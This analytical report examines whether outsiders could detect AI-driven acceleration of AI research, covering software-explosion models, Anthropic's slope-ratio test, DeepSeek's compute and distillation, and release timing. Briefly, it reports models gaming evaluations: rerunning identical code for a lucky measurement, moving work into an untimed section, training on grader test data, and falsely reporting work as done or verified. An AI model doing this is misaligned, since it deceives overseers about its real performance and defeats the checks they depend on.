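If the true uplift in early 2026 was between 1.5x and 4x, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. An outsider would find it very hard to detect a speedup near the low end of that range.

### Full automation and the software explosion

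When AI systems can do every part of the research, the supply of researchers depends on the supply of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson say that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably millions within a few years. They estimate that AI software, meaning everything apart from the hardware, has doubled in efficiency about every six months. They guess that with so many automated researchers, the doubling time might fall to a month or two.

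The pace might then keep rising, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Eth and Davidson imagine one AI system that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The toy model then reaches infinite progress after eight months, though physical limits would stop a real laboratory long before that.

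Eth and Davidson use a single number, r, to describe how the pace would change. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 3, they would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

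The best evidence on r comes from image-recognition software, for which Epoch AI estimated a value of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its central estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These figures cover only efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raised them to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after a model's main training, reaching a best guess of 1 to 4.

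### Would compute stop the explosion?

Those estimates all come from years when researchers gained more hardware each year, so some of the progress that Eth and Davidson credit to extra researchers may have come from extra experiments. To allow for this, they cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. Greenblatt's equation gives almost the same answer. If compute stays fixed, only the labour exponent matters, and multiplying 1 to 4 by his exponent of 0.55 gives 0.55 to 2.2. His lowest labour exponent, 0.3, gives 0.3 to 1.2, in which case progress would probably fizzle.

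Eth and Davidson reply that automated researchers could make better use of the hardware. As training becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers might catch more mistakes before running an experiment and stop failing ones sooner. They could also focus on work that needs less compute, such as adjusting a finished model or building better tools around it.

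The objection holds if the best new algorithms are useful only with large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only as long as there is enough training compute to use it. A laboratory that automated its research without buying more chips would then progress quickly for a while and stop. But they also note that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that don't need larger runs, and find them.

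Training time is another limit, since companies take months to train their most capable models. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion more than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of 10 to build a stronger model. Repeating this would make each generation of models arrive sooner.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

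Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out how close current AI is to this kind of loop. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even when human staff and compute stop growing. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the first number at about 1, because efficiency and research effort had been growing at the same rate. They set the third at about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second is nearly unknown, but it would have to be at least 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

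Between February 2025 and mid-2026 the best public Claude model gained 16 points. If the uplift to Anthropic's researchers rose from nothing to 4x over that time, it grew about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. At 15% per point, the uplift would have had to reach about 9x. Even 9% may be too high, because it assumes that research speeds up as much as staff productivity. If research instead scales with labour to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent, a 4x uplift adds only about 5% per point.

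However, the calculation averages over a period in which AI was becoming much more useful, and recent models may add more per point than early ones did. In a separate note on the paper (METR, 2026), co-authors Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say that nobody can yet rule out a substantial acceleration. They consider the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the chain.

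The loop could also speed up and then stall, because AI may be better at some kinds of research than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests this by comparing an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples first. If a training run's cost is split equally between two steps and AI can improve only one of them, AI can at most halve the cost of the run. According to The Decoder, METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's 82 successive improvements had already made training 33 times as fast. The AI models started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions.

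A self-sustaining loop of AI research might be invisible at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research much like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 if each small gain in capability produces a larger one in the next generation. If the number is only slightly above 1, the gains grow too slowly to distinguish from ordinary progress. Even with unlimited research effort, the gains can grow only as fast as new generations of AI arrive. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, for example, a small gain would take almost three years to grow tenfold.

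Burtsev adds that progress can be fast without self-amplification, because a laboratory has more money, people or compute. Laboratories that learn from one another can also form a self-amplifying loop together when none would alone.

### Why the same evidence can support opposite forecasts

Participants in CSET's workshop were not sure that more data on automation would settle which of these models is right. They described four ways automation could unfold. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of the work, the productivity boost rises from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and beyond, and progress explodes. In the second, AI takes over just as much, but the research yields too little to keep the improvements going. In the third, which follows Amdahl's law, AI speeds up coding and experiments while people remain the bottleneck elsewhere. In the fourth, human researchers keep finding new kinds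 of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress is fast but people remain central to it.

Early on, all four would look much the same. Someone who expected slow progress might treat models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence. Someone who expected an explosion could answer that the models only lacked the right software tools and would catch up quickly once they had them. If AI instead took over more and more tasks, the second person would see the start of an explosion. The first would reply that AI had taken the tasks that were easiest to define and check, and would soon reach the hard ones. CSET concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

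### Which stages of automation would show

Outsiders probably couldn't detect the effect of AI coding help on the pace of progress. A coding uplift of 1.5x to 2x gives a progress multiplier of only 1.1x to 1.3x with either exponent. Even with access to Anthropic's unreleased models, METR could only place the company's speed-up between 1.5x and 2.8x. An outsider's error would be larger, and the speed-up might be fading by the time enough models had been released to measure it.

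If AI-led projects raised the uplift to between 4x and 10x, progress would run between 1.3 and 2.5 times as fast. An analyst would probably notice a lasting change near the top of that range but could easily miss one near the bottom. The speed-up would be smaller in a country short of chips, because AI researchers run on hardware that could otherwise run experiments. In Greenblatt's equation, moving a fifth of the experiment compute to AI researchers slows algorithmic progress by about 10%, before counting the work those researchers do.

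Full automation would be obvious if Forethought's guess about doubling times is right. Software that doubled in efficiency every month or two would improve by a factor of between 64 and about 4,000 in a year, compared with 4 today, and no plausible mistake about the rival's hardware could explain that. Even a fizzle with an r of 0.7 would raise the calculated rate of algorithmic progress to roughly 30x in the first year. But it might not show up on a capability index. Forethought's rough comparison suggests that if the rival had stopped adding chips, its models would improve about as fast as leading models do now with growing hardware, so an analyst who did not know the rival's hardware had stopped growing would see nothing odd.

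If experiments are the bottleneck, even full automation may not speed up progress enough to stand out. In the earlier example, waiting for experiments took 45% of a project's time, so infinitely fast researchers made algorithmic progress 2.2 times as fast. With a third of progress still coming from larger training runs, overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. METR measured a slightly larger speed-up at Anthropic, where people were still directing the research.

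## Can a jump in pace be traced to automation?

A rival's pace can nearly double because AI is helping its researchers, because AI has replaced them but still has to wait for experiments, or for reasons unrelated to AI. The developer itself can best tell which, because it has every test score, knows how much compute each model used, and can ask its staff what they did. Anthropic tried to identify the cause in April 2026, when its own measure of model capability began rising much faster, and it concluded that human researchers were responsible.

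### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the slope ratio as a test for the second condition.

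The test relies on a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take each Claude model at its best setting, and drop any model that did not beat all the earlier ones.
2. Plot the scores against time and choose a date at which the pace may have changed (the breakpoint).
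3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to those after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

The ratio compares the pace after a breakpoint with the pace before it, so a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slopes are almost the same, so the difference comes from the later ones. The steeper of these depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came out only two months after Opus 4.6, with no other record-setting model between them.

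Anthropic checked whether the bend was an accident of its data. It recalculated the ratio with groups of benchmarks and models removed, and it tested whether every past release would have looked like a break in the trend, using only the data available at the time. Mythos Preview still stood above the earlier trend, but the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method. The model's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic was most worried about its choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

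The slope ratio measures overall capability and, unlike the calculation of algorithmic progress, doesn't divide by the growth in compute. A company could therefore make the capability trend steeper just by training a much larger model.

### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the company's pace. The most direct came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them much. Anthropic admitted that this was the reason it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information than it published.

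The second reason is that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research could appear only in later models. Anthropic's third reason was its estimate that a fourfold gain in staff productivity speeds up progress less than twofold.

The fourth was that early reports of AI discoveries had proved overstated. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but a smaller or different one. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, credit became harder to assign once Anthropic had reconstructed the whole timeline. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it had followed up only positive claims and might have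 missed contributions that nobody noticed.

A foreign government could make the second argument from release dates and guess at the third from published surveys, but it could not interview the researchers or reconstruct the timeline of a discovery.

Anthropic relied even more on its daily experience of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, to get a favorable measurement by chance. Anthropic later sampled 886 everyday uses of the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, and found 41 in which it presented an unchecked guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly reported work as done or verified. Such mistakes are good evidence that people still have to supervise the research, but that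 evidence stays in the company's records.

The company was judging its own compliance with its policy, and some of its evidence rested on impressions. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the company's autonomy tests had reached their limits and that it was "going on vibes," and he saw no sign that it was fixing this.

Outsiders can partly test whether a model is able to do research. Testers with early access gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution had five key insights. It found four of them, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to devise, build and test those four. But the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, and the problem was unusually easy to check. A government could give similar problems to any rival model it can download. It would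 learn whether the model could do some of the research, but not whether the laboratory was using it that way.

### One jump or a faster pace?

A model that scores well above the trend has two simple explanations. Suppose a laboratory normally gains 14 points a year and then releases a model 6 points above its trend. It may have made a single discovery worth 6 points while still gaining 14 a year. Or its pace may have doubled to 28 points a year about five months earlier. Both explanations fit the score at release, but they lead to different forecasts. A model released two months later should gain about 2.3 points if there was a single jump and about 4.7 if the pace has doubled. After a year, the gap between the forecasts is 14 points.

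Anthropic's later models provided some evidence. In the system card for Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, the company fitted a line to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that line, or less than a month of progress at the old rate. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress.

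| Claude model, in order of release | Score on Anthropic's index | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 5.8 points above the old trend |
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 1 point above the old trend |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | About as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | On the higher line set by the Mythos models |

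The scores come from different system cards and are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time it adds models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did not beat Mythos Preview, so they did not affect the slope ratio. Anthropic left the ratios unchanged when it added Opus 4.8.

thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded from the position of Opus 4.7 that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. If that is right, the bend came mainly from a larger model, and the company's smaller models were improving as before. This is a different explanation from the research advances that Anthropic described, although both may be true, since researchers may have to solve new problems before they can train a larger model.

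Mythos 5, in June, was the first model to beat Mythos Preview, so it was the first test of whether the faster pace would continue. It scored 2.4 points higher after two months, almost exactly what the old rate predicts. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued from a higher starting point, which it considered inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next. The evidence for this was weaker than the match suggests, because the 95% intervals were wide, running from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 and from 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview. The 4.7-point gain expected from a doubled pace would also have fitted easily within those margins.

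Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. thezvi noted that it was the first Opus on the higher Mythos line, although it cost half as much to use. The Opus models had gained about 8 points in the three months since Opus 4.7, more than twice the old rate. Anthropic may have used the larger model to teach the smaller one, applied its better training methods to it, or got more help from AI. The index can't separate these possibilities. In July, Anthropic again judged that it had not crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the September model as another advance.

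The 1.9x speed-up since October 2025, which METR reported in November and credited mostly to AI, is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier judgements. If AI was responsible for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In June, Anthropic had said its internal measures showed much less than a lasting doubling, with gains mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. Both assessments could be right, because METR also examined models that finished training between July and October. But the period METR studied also includes the Mythos Preview jump, which Anthropic had credited to people. Even with inside access, the answer depends on which months an analyst includes and how much of an early jump they attribute to AI.

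### When a steady pace is informative

Anthropic calls its measure of overall acceleration a rule-out test. If AI had sharply accelerated research, capability as a whole should have grown faster. If capability has not grown faster, the company can be reasonably sure that AI hasn't sharply accelerated research. Faster growth only calls for more inquiry, because it can also come from more staff, better tools or extra compute. Anthropic did not want these to trigger its threshold, since it was looking for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

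The logic is sound for Anthropic because it can test its own best models. An outsider who cannot do that may be measuring models that Anthropic has already surpassed. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it published a chart on which the new model fell short of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. An analyst who tested only generally available models that week would have found Opus 4.7 on the old trend and reported that the pace had not changed, while Anthropic's own index showed a bend of 1.86x or more.

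If Anthropic's account of the cause is correct, that analyst would have been right about automation, but only by luck, because the test would have given the same result if AI had designed Mythos Preview. Anthropic at least announced that it had a better model. If a rival doesn't disclose its best system, a foreign government won't know that its negative result is uninformative.

The test can also fail when the analyst sees every model, if something else slows down while AI speeds up algorithmic progress. In Greenblatt's rough split, better algorithms provide two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs provide one third. Suppose a country short of chips stops making its training runs larger, and AI makes its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Overall progress then runs at 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 times the old pace, so the analyst would see a steady index and miss a considerable speed-up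 in research. Counting the rival's chips would help, because the analyst would then know that the index should have slowed.

Tests meant to rule out research acceleration also stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic used to give its models a group of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not accelerate research much. One task was to make a computation run faster, and the company considered a 300-fold improvement equal to about 40 hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved about 399-fold. By June, Anthropic's best model passed every task in the group at the human level except a compiler problem, on which it scored 85% against a threshold of 90%. The company no longer relies on these tasks to rule anything out.

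High scores need checking too. In one task, Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a small model, but it moved the work to an untimed part of the program. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts after examining the transcripts, which an outsider who sees only a rival's published scores would not have.

### Automation rose while the public index held steady

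In September 2026 Anthropic published a direct measure of automation, its R&D Automation Index, which classifies the company's AI research work by how much of it Claude does. The share of work that Claude led, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The public record shows no comparable jump in pace. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculated for the period since September 2024. An observer watching only this index would not have guessed that a leading laboratory had handed a quarter of its research work to AI.

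Combined with the Mythos episode, this means that the pace of progress and Claude's share of the work increased at different times. Anthropic's capability index began rising faster when Claude led less than 1% of the work. Claude's share rose greatly over the next six months, but there was no further clear change in pace in the public index or among the models Anthropic added to its own index in June and July.

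Automation could be affecting progress without a visible change in pace, for several reasons. Epoch's index tracks the best model from any company, so a speed-up at Anthropic would not show while OpenAI held the lead. The August work was also too recent to have contributed much to models released by September. Small changes in pace also take time to detect. At 16 points a year, the frontier gains 4 points in three months. If AI made progress 30% faster throughout those months, the gain would be 5.2 points, and a difference of 1.2 points is too small to distinguish from error.

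Anthropic used its own models to make the Automation Index's ratings, so a change in how the models judge the work could affect the trend. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress. If Claude first took over the tasks that were easiest to describe and check, 26% of the work may have produced much less than 26% of the improvement.

A steady index is some evidence against a dramatic acceleration, provided the analyst has seen the rival's best models. It is poor evidence against automation, because a laboratory could move well into AI-led projects while its public results stayed on trend. A government that had decided to act when its rival reached some share of automated work could not tell from those results when that had happened.

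### DeepSeek in January 2025

The best-known attempt by outsiders to explain a rival's unexpected efficiency concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, which it built by training V3 to reason at length. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. On 27 January, Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips.

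Much of the alarm came from a low cost figure. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million. The company calculated this from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not from its actual spending. According to the report, the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial runs.

If final runs made up as small a share of DeepSeek's research compute as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax and Z.ai, a $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $45 million of research compute. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, not counting the cost of V3 itself.

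An analyst who used the headline figures would have overestimated algorithmic progress, because they compare V3 with a single model, Llama 3.1-405B, that was inefficient for its time. Meta used about 30.8 million hours of H100 chip time to train Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024. Five months later, V3 matched or beat it with about an eleventh of the chip time, on less powerful chips. At that rate, algorithms would improve about 300-fold in a year, which even an efficient laboratory with automated researchers might struggle to sustain.

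Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a different comparison in an essay that month, assuming that the cost of reaching a given quality fell about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the training of the American models it resembled, and he considered it about a factor of two behind them, so it could have cost an eighth as much and still been on the ordinary trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3's cost was about what he would have expected. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports, but anyone can check his arithmetic. His conclusion depends on the fourfold rate, which is within the range of published estimates.

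DeepSeek's model was much better than its apparent hardware could explain, as we would expect if DeepSeek had automated its research. But nobody has produced evidence that it had done so at that time, and observers offered three other explanations: better algorithms, copying from American models, and undeclared chips.

### Better algorithms

DeepSeek described many of its methods and let anyone download its models, so other engineers could study and try the techniques. This made the explanation unusually easy to examine. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a short piece of text). The company also stored many numbers at low precision during training and compressed some of the data the model keeps in memory.

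The same details allow a check on the claimed chip time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token. DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining took about 2.66 million of the chip-hours, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is roughly 17% of an H800's top speed at the low precision DeepSeek used for most of the work. This is within the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese companies, so the claim is plausible.

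This test can catch a careless understatement of compute, but not a consistent one. Anyone can count the active parameters in the published model, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it trained on. If it had trained on twice as many tokens as it reported, the calculation would still have worked.

### Undeclared and rented chips

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips to train V3. Alexandr Wang, who would soon co-author *Superintelligence Strategy*, said on television in January 2025 that he understood the company to have about 50,000 H100s, which American export controls barred it from buying. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several types, including weaker ones that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion.

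These numbers are compatible with DeepSeek's report. A company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run, while the rest serve customers and run the experiments in which researchers find better algorithms. An analyst who took 2,048 chips to be the company's total would have underestimated its compute for experiments many times over, and would then have been surprised by how many improvements such a seemingly small laboratory produced. In 2025 the company acknowledged, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*, that it also owned older A100 chips and had used them for preparatory work.

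Later allegations concern more advanced hardware. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips, and had sought remote access to data centres there. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that the company had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were also banned for export to China. Both officials were unnamed and worked for a government with an interest in the matter, and neither provided evidence that outsiders could check.

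Rented chips are harder to count than smuggled ones. A government can photograph a data centre in Malaysia by satellite and trace the chips that went into it through customs, but neither method shows which company is using them over the internet. It could learn more from cloud providers' customer records. If it counts only the chips inside China, it will mistake gains from rented compute for algorithmic progress.

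### Distillation

Distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, lets one company gain progress made by another without repeating the research behind it. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected DeepSeek had done. DeepSeek's V3 model also sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained on web pages can pick up the name from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online.

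In its exchanges with *Nature*'s reviewers, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data would have included text written by AI. Outsiders who have only the finished model can't easily tell deliberate copying from accidental exposure.

The company whose model is being copied has better evidence, because it can examine its customers' accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. That is very little text compared with the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run, but a small dataset can still be useful for training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach several smaller models to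 reason.

A laboratory that relies on distilling the leader's models should fall behind once the leader restricts access, but a laboratory whose own AI does the research should not. Analysts may now be able to test for this difference, because in September 2026 Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, the first Opus model with anti-distillation safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. If the safeguards work, and other American companies adopt similar ones, analysts can watch whether Chinese models lose ground. They would have to wait several months, because a developer can keep using answers it has already collected and may turn to another company's model.

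### Telling the causes apart

Most causes of a jump in pace look alike in the first model that shows it. The evidence that distinguishes them usually comes from the next few models, from information about hardware, or from someone other than the rival. The table lists what an analyst would look for. Several causes can operate together. For example, a laboratory that automates some of its research may also be buying chips and copying competitors.

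| Cause | Trace it leaves | What would help tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | Algorithmic progress rises and stays high, or keeps rising, over several models | Staff and experiment compute have not grown enough to explain it. Inside the laboratory, records show AI leading the work |
| A discovery by human researchers | One jump, then the old rate from a higher level | The next two or three record-setting models. Published methods that other laboratories can reproduce |
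| A much larger training run | The largest model is above trend and smaller ones stay on it | Chip counts, and the model's size, speed and price |
| More compute for experiments | Algorithmic progress rises gradually after new data centres open | Estimates of all research compute, not just the final run |
| Undeclared or rented chips | Models look too good for their declared compute | Compute calculated from the model's size and training data, chip sales records, cloud providers' customer lists |
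| Distillation or copying | Rapid progress towards the frontier, which slows near it | Account records at the company being copied, and the rival's pace after that company restricts access |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores rise on familiar tests and much less on new ones | New tests that the developer has not seen |

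## What do the timing and number of model releases reveal?

Release dates are the easiest evidence for a foreign government to collect, because companies announce their models publicly. If AI speeds up a laboratory's research, the gaps between its releases should shrink.

If AI speeds up a laboratory's research, the gaps between its model releases should shrink by a smaller proportion than the research time does. Suppose a laboratory spends four months developing better methods, two months training a model and one month testing it. If AI doubles the speed of the development stage, a new model comes out every five months instead of every seven. The laboratory could also keep releasing a model every seven months and use the extra research to make each one better. An analyst therefore has to know how much each model improves on the last as well as how often models appear. A laboratory that gains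 4 points on a capability index every three months is progressing as fast as one that gains 16 points once a year.

### Seventeen changes of lead

Epoch AI has traced which model held the highest score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) at each date since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

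The lead among AI models now changes more often but in smaller steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it changed at least six times while the top score rose by 11.3 points. That is less than 2 points per change and about 16 points a year, an ordinary rate for the period. Measuring research speed by how often the lead changes would wrongly suggest that progress had become about seven times as fast.

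Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of lead, so some of the steps are too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 150.5 points to 150.0, although the uncertainty range for its score ran from 147.4 to 157.3. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and missed the record by 0.3 points.

The number of competitors also affects how long each model leads. If one company sets a new record every six months and has no close rivals, each of its models leads for six months. If three companies each set a record every six months on evenly staggered dates, the lead changes every two months, even though none of them has sped up. GPT-4's long lead shows how long rivals took to catch up with OpenAI, not how fast OpenAI was working.

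### Twenty releases from three Chinese laboratories

To judge one rival, an analyst needs that rival's own release dates and has to separate new base models from refreshed versions. A base model comes from a new pretraining run, while a refreshed version is an existing base model that the company has trained further. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute help to tell them apart, since a refreshed version usually has about the same total as the model it came from. For example, Epoch AI estimates 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for each of Z.ai's GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7. Many of the newest models have no estimate, so the analyst has to rely on their version numbers.

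The table lists releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai between January 2025 and July 2026. Most of the data come from Epoch AI. Kimi K3's release date comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The last column is inferred from the compute estimates and model names.

| Laboratory | Model | Release date | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI score | Likely type |
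|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | – | – | Refreshed V3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (March version) | 24 March 2025 | 3.3 | 137.1 | Refreshed |
| DeepSeek | R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.0 | Refreshed |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.8 | Refreshed |
| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 4.2 | 144.9 | Refreshed |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.6 | Refreshed |
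| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 | New base |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 3.0 | 140.4 | New base |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (September version) | 5 September 2025 | 3.0 | 141.0 | Refreshed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 4.2 | 146.1 | Refreshed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.4 | Unclear |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | – | 151.4 | Refreshed |
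| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 Code | 12 June 2026 | – | 150.1 | Refreshed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | – | – | New base |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | By 5 August 2025 | 4.4 | – | New base |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | 4.4 | 141.0 | Refreshed |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 4.4 | 143.8 | Refreshed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | – | 146.5 | New base |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | – | 150.7 | Refreshed |
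| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | – | 152.7 | Refreshed |

Only five of the 20 releases look like new base models. Kimi K2.5 could be a sixth, because it took almost twice as much compute as K2, although it kept the K2 name.

Moonshot's apparent acceleration depends on one specialised product, K2.7 Code. With it included, the last three gaps between Moonshot's releases were 83, 53 and 34 days, which is the pattern an analyst would expect if AI were shortening its research. However, K2.7 Code was a version for programmers that scored lower than K2.6. Without it, the last three gaps were 82, 83 and 87 days, the last being the gap between K2.6 and Kimi K3.

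DeepSeek seems to be slowing down. It released six models in 2025 and then nothing for almost five months until V4. All six were developed from V3, which came out in December 2024, while V4 took more than twice as much compute as any of them. An update isn't always an improvement, either. V3.1 scored about 3 points below the version of R1 released three months earlier.

Since GLM-4.6, Z.ai has released a model every seven to twelve weeks. Its score rose by 11.8 points in the eight and a half months to June 2026, or almost 17 points a year, close to the pace of the world's best models. Neither the release dates nor the scores suggest a sudden change.

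Counting only new base models would remove most of this noise, but they are rare. DeepSeek's last two came 16 months apart. An analyst would have to wait for a third to see whether the interval had shortened.

American companies' version names are no more reliable. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. During those 29 months it released several important models under other names, such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in four sizes within twelve days.

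### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

Companies also time their releases to suit the market. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that describes a brutal price war in China, which has more than 1,100 large language models. A company in such a market has good reason to release every small improvement, however long the research took.

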